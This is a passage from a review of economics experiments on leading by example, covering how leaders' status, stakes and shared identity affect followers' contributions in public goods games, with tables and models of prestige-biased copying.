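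| Leader's stake | Each high-stake follower | Each low-stake follower | All three followers | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.50 |

A high-stake leader makes money by giving more, while a low-stake leader loses a little, and Yu and Kocher find the same pattern in leaders' actual earnings. But an extra token from a low-stake leader leads the group to contribute more. This is partly because a low-stake leader has two high-stake followers and a high-stake leader has only one. Low-stake followers also responded weakly to high-stake leaders. Yu and Kocher think followers choose whichever idea of fairness suits them, so people who gain little from the project feel entitled to let those who gain more pay for it. The estimates are imprecise, but they show how a leader can give more and have fewer people follow the example.

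Yu and Kocher cite two experiments, one by Collins and one by Dasgupta and Orman, in which groups contributed more when the members who could contribute most cheaply went first. They also cite Ananyev, who, like them, found that leading by example does little for groups whose members have unequal stakes.

Members may also differ in how much they can give. In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) formed groups of four, giving one "star" 76 tokens and the other three members 48 each. Each group could choose among 12 projects, which paid out only if they received at least 132 tokens. The star preferred one project, while the other three members either shared a single favourite or liked three projects equally well. The star moved first, last or at the same time as everyone else.

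Groups did better when the star went first or last than when everyone moved together. If the other three had no single favourite, it worked best for the star to go first, because this showed everyone where to put their tokens. These groups tended to settle on the star's preferred project. If the other three shared a favourite, the star was more useful going last and making up any shortfall, and the group backed the majority's project regardless of when the star moved. Stars contributed more than the others, though not excessively. The timing that produced the most successes also gave both the star and the other members their highest earnings.

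Corazzini and colleagues never let an ordinary member go first alone, so their results can't show whether people follow a star more readily than they follow an ordinary member. A star who goes first in this game mainly helps people agree on a project, which is easier than persuading them to contribute when they would earn more by keeping their money.

### Leaders who belong to the same group

A leader's traits may matter less to followers than whether the leader shares their group identity. Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2013), in *Group identity and leading-by-example*, tested the effect of shared identity in groups with one leader and two followers. When all three shared an identity, average contributions were more than 30% higher than when the experimenters created no identities. The benefit disappeared if only one follower shared the leader's identity, or if the two followers shared an identity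 that the leader lacked.

The 30% figure covers leaders and followers together, so it doesn't show whether leaders set a better example or followers copied more closely. It does suggest that a leader who unites one team may have no such advantage in a mixed one. Religious differences may even do harm. Keuschnigg and Schikora (2014) ran an experiment with 432 Hindu and Muslim participants in India, reported in *The Dark Side of Leadership*. Yu and Kocher summarise its result as showing that leading by example is likely to reduce cooperation in culturally diverse populations.

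### Which results have appeared more than once

The best-supported result is that people who care about what others receive are more likely to go first. Charitable donations predicted this in Lyon, choices about dividing money in Konstanz and Munich, and follower tables in Montpellier. Like Arbak and Villeval, Yu and Kocher also found that volunteers are no more influential than appointed leaders, although generous people had again left the pool of followers by volunteering.

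The evidence on gender is weaker. Men were more likely to lead in Lyon and Konstanz but not in Montpellier, and the Nottingham and Lyon data show no clear difference in how much men and women give as leaders. The results for field of study, Machiavellianism and cognitive reflection each come from a single experiment.

Researchers who test many traits will find some apparent effects by chance. Bruttel and Fischbacher report 15 comparisons of preferences, risk tolerance and gender between early leaders, late leaders and non-leaders. Five are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so at least one of the five probably reflects a real difference. But none has a *p*-value below about 0.003, the threshold under the simplest correction for 15 tests, so it is hard to say which of the five to believe.

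Small samples also miss real effects. In Konstanz, openness had a correlation of 0.14 with leading, the largest of the five personality dimensions but not significant. If that is the true correlation, an experiment with 96 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and a reliable test would need around 400 people. The weak link with openness in Lyon could therefore be real, and so could modest effects of risk tolerance.

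Fernández-Duque and Hiscox changed their conclusion as their sample grew. Only 20 of their initial 93 first movers in the United States gave extra, and 16 of those 20 then avoided having influence. They concluded that expectations were driving people to lead. A journal's editors encouraged them to collect more data, and after adding 301 first movers in Mexico, they decided that altruism was the better explanation. None of the Nottingham, Konstanz and Montpellier experiments was much larger than the first American sample.

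## Do people copy a high-status first mover more in the laboratory?

Two laboratory experiments suggest that people copy a leader more when that leader has high status, though the evidence is thin. In the Pittsburgh experiment, high-status leaders also gave much more than low-status ones, and their own giving raised the total more than the extra copying did. In the Valencia experiment, followers copied high-status leaders more closely, but groups with high-status leaders contributed about as much as other groups.

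### How experimenters create status

Outside the laboratory, high-status people tend to differ from others in many ways besides status. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, give the example of gender. If men count as high-status and women are more inclined to reciprocate, pairs with a male leader and a female follower may do well even if nobody cares about status. People may also disagree about who ranks above whom.

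The same problem affects an experiment by Glaeser and co-authors (2000), which Kumru and Vesterlund cite. The experiment measured status by characteristics such as family education, and in a trust game, other players were more trustworthy toward people of higher status. This is consistent with status prompting better treatment, but people from educated families may differ from others in more than status.

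To avoid this problem, researchers can create their own status ranking. Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) did this in *Status in Markets*, using a market where a range of prices would have balanced supply and demand, so status could influence the price. They gave high status to either the buyers or the sellers, and the high-status side captured more of the gains in both cases.

In some sessions of that market, the experimenters assigned status using a quiz of five obscure economics questions with numerical answers. They added up each person's answers and used the sum to decide who joined the "star" group, regardless of whether the answers were correct. In other sessions, they openly assigned people to the groups at random. Kumru and Vesterlund report that status had a larger effect when it was openly random, and that Ball and colleagues attributed this to participants finding the quiz unfair.

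Kumru and Vesterlund therefore used ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many days there are in a non-leap year. Only the last one counted, which was how many millions of dollars the University of Pittsburgh had received from the National Institutes of Health between 1995 and 2002. In half the sessions, the people with the highest answers became stars, and in the other half, those with the lowest did. Participants heard only that their quiz score would determine their group.

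The experimenters then held an award ceremony, calling the stars to the front one by one and giving each a ribbon to wear and a shiny black folder with a gold star on it. Everyone applauded. The stars then sat in the front two rows, among gold stars on the walls and computers. The others collected plain yellow folders and sat at the back. Unlike the stars in Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, these stars had no more money to contribute than anyone else.

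The ceremony seems to have worked. Stars looked pleased with themselves and often carried their folders and ribbons when they went to collect their pay. Several asked to keep the ribbons. But when participants explained their decisions in a survey at the end, only one mentioned the stars, so any effect on giving was probably not conscious. The ribbon was also a weak form of status because it gave others little reason to think its wearer was worth learning from. These results are therefore better evidence about rank than about prestige.

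### Leading with and without a star

In Kumru and Vesterlund's experiment, 96 people took part in eight sessions of 12. In each of 12 rounds, a star played anonymously with someone from the other group, and partners changed from round to round. Each player could either take $1 or contribute, which gave both players 75 cents and so cost the contributor 25 cents. The stars moved first in four sessions and second in the other four.

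| | High-status leader, low-status follower | Low-status leader, high-status follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader contributed | 55% | 33% |
| Follower contributed after leader did | 45% | 30% |
| Follower contributed after leader did not | 6% | 5% |
| Contributions per pair, out of 2 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Leader's earnings over 12 rounds | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Follower's earnings over 12 rounds | $16.10 | $14.60 |

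Pairs contributed 80% more when the high-status player went first. Contributions fell over time, as they usually do in such games, but the gap persisted. In the first six rounds, pairs with a high-status leader made 0.99 contributions on average, compared with 0.62 for other pairs. In the last six, the averages were 0.65 and 0.30.

The table shows that high-status leaders were more effective in both ways: they set a better example, and followers copied it more often. The formula from the start, total = *a* + (1 + *b*)*L*, separates the two effects. Because players here gave all or nothing, its terms are rates. The follower's response, *b*, is 45% − 6%, or 0.39, for high-status leaders and 30% − 5%, or 0.25, for low-status leaders.

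| Leader contributes as often as | Followers respond as they did to | Contributions per pair | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-status leaders | Low-status leaders | 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.33 = 0.47 | 0 |
| Low-status leaders | High-status leaders | 0.06 + 1.39 × 0.33 = 0.52 | About one sixth |
| High-status leaders | Low-status leaders | 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.55 = 0.74 | About three quarters |
| High-status leaders | High-status leaders | 0.06 + 1.39 × 0.55 = 0.83 | All |

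If followers had copied low-status leaders as closely as they copied high-status ones, but the low-status leaders had still given the same amounts, only about a sixth of the gap would have closed. The difference in the leaders' own giving accounts for about three quarters of it. The small remainder comes from the two effects combined, since followers also copied the high-status leaders' extra contributions more closely.

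### Why did high-status leaders give more?

Closer copying may matter more than this calculation suggests, because it can give leaders a reason to contribute. At these payoffs, a leader gains by contributing if that raises the follower's chance of contributing by at least 33 percentage points. High-status leaders raised it by 39 points and gained about 4 cents on average from each contribution. Low-status leaders raised it by 25 points and lost about 6 cents. A selfish leader who knew these rates would have contributed only if they had high status.

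Kumru and Vesterlund infer from leaders' contributions that leaders anticipated how followers would respond, but the pattern over time fits only partly. In the first six rounds, a contribution from a high-status leader raised the follower's chance of contributing by 46 percentage points, which made giving clearly profitable for the leader. In the last six rounds, it raised the chance by only 31 points, slightly too little for the leader to break even. High-status leaders still gave 46% of the time in those rounds, twice as often as low-status leaders. The high-status leaders may have been slow to notice the change or had other reasons to give.

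Kumru and Vesterlund reject the explanation that winning a star made people feel generous, because high-status followers gave less often than low-status followers, 13% of the time compared with 27%. Much of that difference arises because high-status followers faced leaders who gave less often. But even when the leader had contributed, high-status followers gave only 30% of the time, so a star alone didn't make people generous. It could still have made them feel that they ought to set an example when they led.

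Kumru and Vesterlund cite an older bargaining experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in which people who had earned their role felt entitled to it and made less generous offers. This suggests that leaders who believed they had won their position in a quiz might instead have kept more for themselves.

High-status players earned less when they went first, averaging $12.80 as leaders and $14.60 as followers, even though the leaders they followed were less generous. The pair together earned about $2 more over the session when the high-status player led. Cooperative leaders in Nottingham faced the same conflict between their own earnings and the group's. The result also counts against a prediction of Kumru and Vesterlund's model that high-status people will volunteer to lead because others want to be associated with them. A high-status leader would have more to gain with several followers instead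 of one.

### How strong is the evidence on copying?

The evidence that status made leaders give more is stronger than the evidence that it made followers copy them. In each of the four sessions with high-status leaders, leaders contributed more often than in any of the four sessions with low-status leaders. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014, the lowest *p*-value possible when comparing four sessions with four others.

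The difference in copying has a *p*-value of 0.079 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.16. The rates also come from fewer decisions than the number of participants might suggest. Followers copied roughly 72 of the 159 contributions that high-status leaders made, and 29 of the 96 that low-status leaders made. Chance could plausibly have produced a difference this large between two sets of four sessions.

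The experiment also lacked a neutral treatment in which nobody had a star, so it can't show directly whether high status helps a leader or low status harms one. As a substitute, Kumru and Vesterlund use an earlier experiment by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), which had a very similar game but no status differences. Leaders in that experiment contributed 27% of the time and followers copied them 33% of the time, close to the 33% and 30% for low-status leaders. This suggests that a star helps and that lacking one does little harm. Players in the earlier experiment also contributed almost the same amount whether they moved in turn or at the same time, so an ordinary leader added almost nothing in this kind of game. However, comparing two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing treatments within one, because the participants and procedures may have differed.

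Followers might have copied the stars because they thought people who did well on a quiz understood the game better. Kumru and Vesterlund reply that followers would then also have copied stars who kept their money, whereas followers gave 5% or 6% of the time after any leader who kept everything. This test is unconvincing because a rate of 5% has almost no room to fall. They argue more convincingly that the game was very simple, and that followers who doubted the judgement of people with low scores should have copied low-status leaders less than leaders with no status.

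### Is it the leader's status or the follower's?

Reversing the order of moves in Pittsburgh changed the follower's status as well as the leader's, because every pair had one high-status and one low-status player. People without stars may have copied more because of their own low status rather than the leader's high status. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would also need pairs in which both players had stars and pairs in which neither did.

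*Social Status and Social Learning*, by Zakharov and Bondarenko, provides some evidence that the follower's own rank matters. They paired up 184 people in Moscow and asked them to guess a hidden number between −7 and 7. Each person received a clue, the hidden number plus a random error, and made a guess, then guessed again after seeing their partner's guess. Both partners had equally good information and earned more for accurate guesses, so it made sense to copy a partner to some extent, whatever that person's status.

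Zakharov and Bondarenko assigned status at random. Before the guessing game, one person in each pair became an "allocator", who could share money with the other, a "receiver", over five rounds. The screen reminded players of these roles during the game. Receivers relied on their partner's guess about as much as allocators did. The estimated difference in the weight they gave it was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.09. By comparison, someone using the information as well as possible would have given the partner's guess a weight of about 0.65.

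People who rated their own status higher relied less on their partner: the weight they gave to the partner's guess fell by 0.08 for each standard deviation increase in self-rated status. How highly they rated their partner's status made no difference. If this also holds in cooperation games, some of the copying in Pittsburgh may have come from followers who felt low in status, rather than from special regard for the leader.

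The result doesn't settle whether people copy high-status first movers more. Being an allocator hardly raised people's view of their own status (*p* = 0.58), so the experiment may not have created a difference in status. People who rate their own status highly may also differ in confidence or other qualities. Copying a guess can earn the follower money, whereas copying a contribution in a one-round game costs money, so someone might ignore status when looking for information but still want to join a respected person in giving.

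### Leaders with the best and worst quiz scores

Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, tested the effect of a leader's status in groups that stayed together. A press release from Rice University, *Low-status leaders are ignored* (2010), describes the design. The researchers divided 80 people into groups of four. Each player had 50 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and every contributed token paid half a token to each of the four members. The leader was the member with the highest score on a trivia quiz in half the groups and the member with the lowest score in the other half. Everyone knew how the leader was chosen.

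After each of the 20 rounds, followers saw the leader's contribution and their own earnings, while the leader saw each follower's contribution. Followers could therefore respond to the leader only in the next round, whereas in the Pittsburgh game a follower knew the leader's choice before making their own.

Eckel and colleagues report that followers copied high-status leaders "more systematically", but average contributions were between 40% and 50% of the tokens under both high-status and low-status leaders. Contributions from high-status leaders and their followers changed little over the rounds. Low-status leaders gave more over time, while their followers gave less. Because high-status leaders did not raise their contributions, close copying earned the group no extra money.

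Rick Wilson, one of the researchers, concludes in *Low-status leaders are ignored* that high-status leaders should risk giving a lot because followers will do the same. The average behaviour in the experiment doesn't establish this, since high-status leaders tended to keep their giving steady. With four players, each receiving half a token for every token given, a leader breaks even on an extra token if each follower responds by giving an extra third of a token. Followers might have responded that strongly to an increase, but steady giving provides little evidence about this.

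Habit could also explain the pattern of copying. If the leader and followers all barely change what they give, the followers will appear to imitate the leader. In groups with low-status leaders, the leader may also have been responding to the followers, giving more to rescue the group when contributions fell. Their contributions would then have moved apart even if the followers were paying some attention to the leader. The strategy method would avoid this problem.

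Using quiz scores also makes the effect of status harder to separate from the effect of ability. The best and worst scorers differed in their knowledge of trivia, and perhaps in other abilities, whereas the stars in Pittsburgh got their rank from a nearly arbitrary rule. Both experiments found results in the same direction, which makes it more credible that status draws imitation. But neither experiment varied the leader's status while keeping the follower's fixed, because the lowest scorer in a group has followers who scored higher.

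Eckel and Wilson studied status in coordination games in 2007. Players in these games do best when their choices fit together, so each has a selfish reason to follow a player whom everyone can see. A high-status player can help simply because everyone expects the others to follow that player. Eckel, Fatas and Wilson later used a harder test, because followers in their game lost money by giving.

### When low-status leaders can punish

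After the first 20 rounds in Valencia, leaders and followers played another 20 in which they could punish each other. Each punishment cost both the punisher and the target money. *Leadership success linked to social status* (Martinez, 2011) reports that low-status leaders punished much more often than high-status leaders. Contributions rose substantially in groups with low-status leaders, but only slightly in groups with high-status leaders.

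Low-status leaders paid for this increase, because their followers punished them in return and they ended up with considerably less money than anyone else in the experiment. Catherine Eckel told Martinez that respected leaders can get others to cooperate without such controls. Eichenseer's finding that leaders are more effective when a game includes rewards or punishments may therefore apply mainly to leaders who don't already command respect.

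Punishment always came after 20 rounds without it, so followers who had spent those rounds ignoring a low-status leader may have resented punishment more than a new group would. Eckel also advises organisations to avoid choosing leaders arbitrarily or by a process that people see as unfair. The experiment doesn't test that advice directly, because it compares leaders chosen for high or low scores on the same quiz rather than leaders chosen by fair or unfair procedures.

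### Does high status make people give more?

Status raised leaders' contributions in Pittsburgh but not in Valencia, where low-status leaders increased theirs over time. Other experiments have tested whether status makes people more willing to contribute when nobody can copy them.

Simpson, Willer and Ridgeway (2012), in *Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action*, argue that status helps groups by coordinating when and how much members contribute. They start from a sociological theory in which people expect more of those with higher status, and these expectations shape what everyone does. They predict that high-status members will contribute earlier, that they will contribute more, and that low-status members will match high-status members more readily than the reverse. They reviewed existing evidence on two of these predictions and ran a preliminary experiment on the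 third, with results that fit the theory.

*Status Characteristics and the Provision of Public Goods* (Tutić and Grehl, 2018) reports a larger test, with 176 students in Germany. Groups of two high-status and two low-status members faced a 60-second countdown. Everyone lost 1 cent per second until two members had each volunteered to pay 40 cents. If fewer than two volunteered in time, each member lost another 40 cents. Players couldn't see who had volunteered until the round ended, so they had no example to copy. They played 15 rounds, each with a new group.

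Tutić and Grehl compared three sources of status. Some students got their status by drawing an envelope at random. Others placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of student success, based on factors such as grades, career prospects and friends, and those in the upper half received high status. A third group believed their status came from their scores on a quiz on strategic reasoning, but the experimenters had assigned the scores at random. In every case, the high-status students received chocolate, soft drinks and better seats.

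When status was openly random, it had no clear effect on who volunteered (*p* = 0.54). When students thought it reflected their standing or ability, those with high status volunteered significantly more often, both with the ladder (*p* = 0.002) and with the supposed quiz (*p* = 0.018). Together, the estimates from these two treatments imply that a typical high-status student would volunteer about 43% of the time and a typical low-status student about 31%. High-status students also volunteered sooner, clearly with the ladder but less clearly with the quiz.

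The quiz treatment gives the cleanest evidence because chance decided who had high status and students didn't know it. Real differences in ability therefore can't explain the result. With the ladder, people who rate themselves highly might have volunteered more anyway, but Tutić and Grehl found no link between ladder position and volunteering once they accounted for the status they had assigned.

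When status seemed meaningful rather than random, group members lost about 68 cents less over the session, out of an average loss of around €7, and groups had two volunteers somewhat more often (*p* = 0.088). Yet the rate of volunteering was no higher. Status may have helped mainly by showing people who was likely to volunteer, so that fewer groups had a lone volunteer whose payment achieved nothing.

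In this game, a second volunteer who steps forward at the start pays 40 cents and avoids a loss of up to €1, so even a selfish player will volunteer if one person already has and no one else seems likely to. In the Pittsburgh game, by contrast, a follower always earned more by keeping the money. The German results are therefore stronger evidence that high-status people take the initiative than that they care more about others.

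Zheng, Schram and Song (2023), in *Social status and prosocial behavior*, looked more directly at selfishness. In their two-player game, one person proposes how much effort each player should put into a joint project. The other then decides both players' actual effort, and departing from the proposal is costly. High-status players were less selfish than low-status ones, taking on relatively more of the effort when they had the final decision. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the sense of responsibility that comes with high status.

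How people get their status seems to matter, but results differ on how. In an early version of this work, Zheng (2016) reported that high-status players were less selfish even when trivial criteria decided who had high status, and that the effect was stronger when players had earned their rank. Tutić and Grehl found no effect when status was openly random, while Ball and colleagues found a larger effect with openly random status than with status based on their quiz. The tasks may explain some of the difference. When status is random, a group has little reason to expect any particular member to volunteer, but someone who has to decide for another person may feel responsible however they got their rank.

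Other people's expectations may add to that feeling. *High-status Individuals are held to higher ethical standards* reports large survey experiments in the United States and China, in which respondents thought people with higher incomes should be more generous. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox found that such expectations partly explain why first movers give extra. High-status leaders in Pittsburgh may have felt a similar pressure, though a gold star is very different from a high income.

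Responsibility may have less effect on leaders whom the group doesn't respect. In an experiment with 142 people, *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* varied status and power independently. Low status made powerful people less helpful but had no such effect on people without power. The leaders in Pittsburgh and Valencia had little formal power, at least before punishment became possible. If the result extends to leaders who can give orders, a leader the group doesn't respect could set a weaker example, and the group could also respond to it less.

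## Why would status or prestige attract imitation?

Followers in Pittsburgh lost 25 cents every time they copied a leader, yet they seem to have copied leaders with a star more often than leaders without one. People may like being associated with someone who ranks above them, or think that such a person knows whether a project is worth supporting. They may have a general habit of learning from respected people. Or they may watch respected people more, which helps a group settle on what to do. When status will work depends on which explanation is right.

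### Wanting to be associated with the leader

Kumru and Vesterlund assume that people like to support the same project as someone of higher status and dislike doing so with someone of lower status. In their model, a player's utility is

1 − *g* + *m*(*g*A + *g*B) + (other player's status − own status) × *g*A × *g*B.

Here *g* is the player's own choice, 1 for giving and 0 for keeping, while *g*A and *g*B are the choices of players A and B. Each contribution pays *m* to both players. Status enters only through the last term, which is zero unless both give.

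Suppose *m* is 0.75, the Pittsburgh value, and A moves first and outranks B by a gap *D*. Once A has given, B gets 1.5 + *D* from giving and 1.75 from keeping, so B copies if *D* is above 0.25. If B will copy, A gets 1.5 − *D* from giving and 1 from keeping, so A gives if *D* is below 0.5.

| Status gap | B's utility from copying (keeping gives 1.75) | A's utility from giving (keeping gives 1) | Outcome |
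|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.75, because B won't copy | Nobody gives |
| 0.4 | 1.90 | 1.10 | Both give |
| 0.6 | 2.10 | 0.90 | Nobody gives |

With a gap of 0.6, B would gladly copy, but A dislikes B's company too much to start.

If B moves first and gives, A gets 1.75 from keeping and only 1.5 − *D* from copying B. A therefore keeps, and B, who foresees this, keeps too. Both also keep when they choose at the same time. When both give, their combined utility rises from 2 to 3 whatever the size of the status gap, because B gains as much in status as A loses.

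In general, the gap must lie between 1 − *m* and 2*m* − 1, which is possible only if *m* is above two thirds. In an all-or-nothing version of the two-player game with £1 and £1.50 tokens, *m* is exactly two thirds, so no gap would work.

The gap may have no upper limit in practice. Lacking a star seemed to hurt leaders in Pittsburgh very little, so Kumru and Vesterlund infer that people hardly mind associating with others of lower status. If they don't mind at all, A gets 1.5 whenever B copies, and any gap above 0.25 is enough.

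This explanation is harder to apply to an anonymous game, where it is unclear what association could mean. Followers in Pittsburgh knew that the leader had a star but never learned who it was, and nobody else saw them join in. Any pleasure they took in associating with the leader must have been private. Donors outside the lab can show off such associations, and one fundraiser told Kumru and Vesterlund that asking prominent people first works well when it lets new money associate with old money.

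### Believing that the leader knows

A contribution can also signal that a project is worth supporting. Hermalin (1998) developed this idea for work teams and Vesterlund (2003) for charities, and Andreoni (2006) also studied lead donations to charities of uncertain quality. A leader who knows that a project is bad loses money by giving to it, so a leader's contribution gives followers some evidence that the project is good.

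Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested this with 192 students in Nottingham. The return on each 1 given was equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and in some sessions only the leader knew which. A follower who knows only these odds expects 0.75 back for each 1 given and should keep the money. But if leaders give only when the return is 0.75 or 1.5, the average return after a leader contributes is 1.125, so a follower gains by copying the leader.

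When only the leader knew the return, groups contributed 50% more if followers could see the leader's choice. Followers copied the leader 81% of the time when the leader contributed and 92% of the time when the leader kept the money. Leaders took advantage of this. At a return of 0.75, they contributed 75% of the time when followers could see their choice and 15% of the time when followers couldn't. The gain in total contributions disappeared when both players knew the return.

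Nobody in that experiment had special status, and followers knew that the leader was informed. Status could strengthen the signal when followers are unsure whether the leader is informed. Suppose a follower sees a contribution and thinks there is a probability *k* that the leader knew the return. If an uninformed leader's contribution tells the follower nothing, the follower expects a return of 0.75 + 0.375*k*, which is above 1 only if *k* is more than two thirds. Such a follower would copy a respected leader who seemed 80% likely to be informed, but not an unknown leader who seemed 50% likely to be, even if both gave the same amount.

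Kumru and Vesterlund explain that wealth has a similar effect in Vesterlund's model. Wealthy donors are willing to spend more on investigating a charity, and they have to give more before anyone finds their gift convincing.

### Learning from respected people

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that prestige attracts people because humans learn from others. They distinguish prestige from dominance, which is status that people get through force or threats. People defer to a dominant person out of fear, and to a prestigious one because they hope to learn something.

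In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) describe how prestige could have evolved in three steps. First, people who could pick out the most skilled members of their group learned more useful things. Learners then competed for access to those experts by offering gifts, help and praise. Finally, newcomers who couldn't judge skill directly could choose whom to learn from by seeing whom others watched and deferred to.

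A learner often can't tell which of an expert's habits matter. Someone learning to hunt might copy the best hunter's early start, prayer before each shot and use of a third feather on the arrow, even if only the feather helps. Henrich and colleagues therefore expect people to copy respected individuals "in bundles". If a respected hunter also shares food or joins every communal project, that behaviour may spread along with the hunting technique.

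Their anthropological examples fit this account. On the Andaman Islands, men gained influence through skill in hunting and warfare, as well as generosity and an even temper. Younger men attached themselves to such a man and helped him with his work. In Melanesia, a "Big Man" held no office and led only as long as people chose to follow him. He rarely had more than 80 followers.

### How copying could produce generous leaders

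A follower who copies a generous leader gives something up, so it isn't obvious why the habit would last. Henrich and colleagues built a model to find out. It leaves out punishment, reputation, repeated dealings and competition between groups, so any cooperation has to come from copying alone.

In this model, children learn either to cooperate or not to, and they are more likely to copy adults with high payoffs. As adults they join random groups of *n* people, each with one high-status leader. Leaders act as they learned to in childhood. Each follower copies the leader with probability *p* and otherwise does what he or she learned in childhood. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally. In the basic version, followers who copy their leader keep the new habit.

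Within any one group, people who don't cooperate still earn more than those who do. But copying makes the members of a group resemble each other, so cooperators are more often surrounded by other cooperators and share in what they produce. Two followers resemble each other because of the leader only if both copied, which has a probability of *p*². In a large group, cooperation spreads if

*b* × *p*² > *c*.

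If followers copy half the time, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. If they copy 70% of the time, about twice is enough. Group size matters most when followers rarely copy. If they copy less than about 20% of the time, cooperation lasts only in groups of fewer than about five, but if they copy more than 80% of the time, a large group does nearly as well as a small one.

If *p* is 0.39, as it was for leaders with a star in Pittsburgh, cooperation in a large group needs a benefit of about 6.6 times the cost. If *p* is 0.25, as it was for leaders without a star, the benefit has to be 16 times the cost. Because the required benefit depends on the square of *p*, a modest difference in copying can change it greatly. This illustration assumes that followers keep the habits they copy, but nobody knows whether the Pittsburgh followers kept any after leaving the laboratory.

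Whether cooperation can spread in a large group also depends on how much of the copied behaviour lasts. If only a share *s* lasts, the condition becomes *b* × *s* × *p*² > *c*. When followers go along out of fear or politeness and then return to their old ways, *s* is zero and cooperation can't spread. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing someone act generously still affected anonymous giving weeks later, so *s* is probably above zero in at least some settings.

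In the model, leaders can also evolve to be more generous than other people. A share *p* of followers copy a leader who cooperates, and the leader benefits from what they contribute. In a large group, natural selection favours genes that make leaders more cooperative if *b* × *p* > *c*. This condition is easier to meet than the one with *p*², so wherever cooperation spreads by copying, selection will also favour generous leaders.

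That requires the genes to affect people only when they lead. If followers with the same genes also give more, they lose what they give without prompting others to copy them. In a group of 100, even a 20% chance that the genes affect followers greatly narrows the conditions under which the genes spread, but in a group of five it matters little. Henrich and colleagues therefore expect prestigious people to be especially generous in small groups but not in large ones.

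Selection doesn't remove the habit of copying either. Once nearly everyone cooperates, people who ignore the leader have usually learned to cooperate anyway, so they do no better or worse than the rest. If working out when not to copy took even a little effort, that would be enough to preserve the habit.

Henrich and colleagues cite the Pittsburgh experiment as support but misstate one result. They should have written that pairs with a high-status leader contributed 80% more; those pairs earned only about 8% more. They acknowledge that in their model, would-be leaders don't compete and prestigious leaders can't attract larger groups than others.

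### Watching the same person

High-status people may also influence a group simply because they attract more attention. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, cite eight studies in which people paid more attention to prestigious individuals than to others. Cheng and colleagues (2013) note that differences in rank often help groups coordinate.

Such attention matters most in coordination games like those that Eckel and Wilson studied. Kumru and Vesterlund describe a model by Andreoni (1998) in which a charity has to cover a fixed cost before it can do anything. Donors may all give, or all hold back because each expects the others to, and announcing an early gift can move them from holding back to giving. A donor whom everyone watches is well placed to make that gift, even if nobody admires the donor or thinks they have special knowledge.

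### Telling the explanations apart

| Situation | Association | Quality signal | Prestige learning | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status leader keeps the money | Status has no effect | Followers give less | Followers give less | Followers give less if matching pays |
| Everyone knows what the project is worth | Status still works | Status has no effect | Status still works | Status works if matching pays |
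| Status comes from an unrelated skill | Status still works | Status works only if it suggests relevant knowledge | Status works, but less well | Status still works |
| Followers don't know who the leader is | Status has no effect | The gift still tells them something | Status has no effect | The gift can still coordinate them |

In Pittsburgh, a star made almost no difference when the leader kept the money. Association predicts this, but the other explanations are consistent with it too. Suppose followers copy as in Henrich and colleagues' model, with a *p* of 0.39 for stars and 0.25 for others, and would give 8% of the time on their own. They would then give about 4.9% of the time after a selfish star and 6% after any other selfish leader. An experiment with 96 people can't reliably detect a difference of one percentage point. A better test would need a game in which most followers give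 without being prompted, so that giving had more room to fall after a selfish leader.

The Pittsburgh results are more informative about quality signals. All participants worked out the payoffs before playing, and the experimenters went through the answers on a blackboard. The leader knew no more about the project than the follower did, so if the extra copying of stars was real, something other than a quality signal caused it. Coordination is also an unlikely cause, because a follower earned more by keeping the money whatever the leader did.

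When followers lack information, a leader's knowledge can still influence them more than status does. In Potters and colleagues' experiment, a contribution by an informed leader raised the follower's chance of giving by 73 percentage points, nearly twice the effect of a star's contribution in Pittsburgh. If people outside the laboratory believe that high-status leaders are better informed, that belief could explain much of those leaders' influence.

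### Does prestige carry over to unrelated matters?

The Pittsburgh quiz had nothing to do with cooperation, so if its stars had any effect, prestige must have carried over from one subject to another. Studies of learning show that prestige does carry over, but more weakly. Henrich and colleagues describe research in Fijian villages, where people were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower. They were also two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from that person, even after the researchers accounted for how much people thought the grower knew about those subjects.

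In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) gave 397 people an online quiz on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. Players could copy another player's answer instead of giving their own. In the second round, they could choose which information to see about the others. They strongly preferred to see how often people had copied each player on the same topic. But when the only alternative was a random identification number, they preferred to see how often people had copied each player on a different topic.

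Copying across subjects was a reasonable choice, because in an earlier experiment with the same quiz, people who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on others. It may therefore reflect a guess that ability is general, rather than a habit of copying respected people in everything. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* also questions whether humans inherit a specialised tendency to copy prestigious people. It argues that biases in whom people copy are either innate and general or specific and learned from culture.

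If prestige is only a shortcut to finding skilled people, it should stop mattering once people can see skill directly. The evidence conflicts. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020), people used prestige only when it was related to success and they couldn't see anyone's score. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson and co-authors in which players designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other designs. When players could see both prestige and scores, they relied on each to a similar extent, even though prestige was unrelated to success. They may have just been used to relying on prestige, because they had spent two rounds with no other information about whom to copy.

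Jiménez and Mesoudi report that the anthropological record offers little support for the idea that people preferentially copy prestigious individuals, although earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for such copying. Chellappoo (2021) argues that people pursuing their own goals could have behaved the same way as the participants in two studies that other researchers cite as evidence of a prestige bias.

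### Does the leader need a name?

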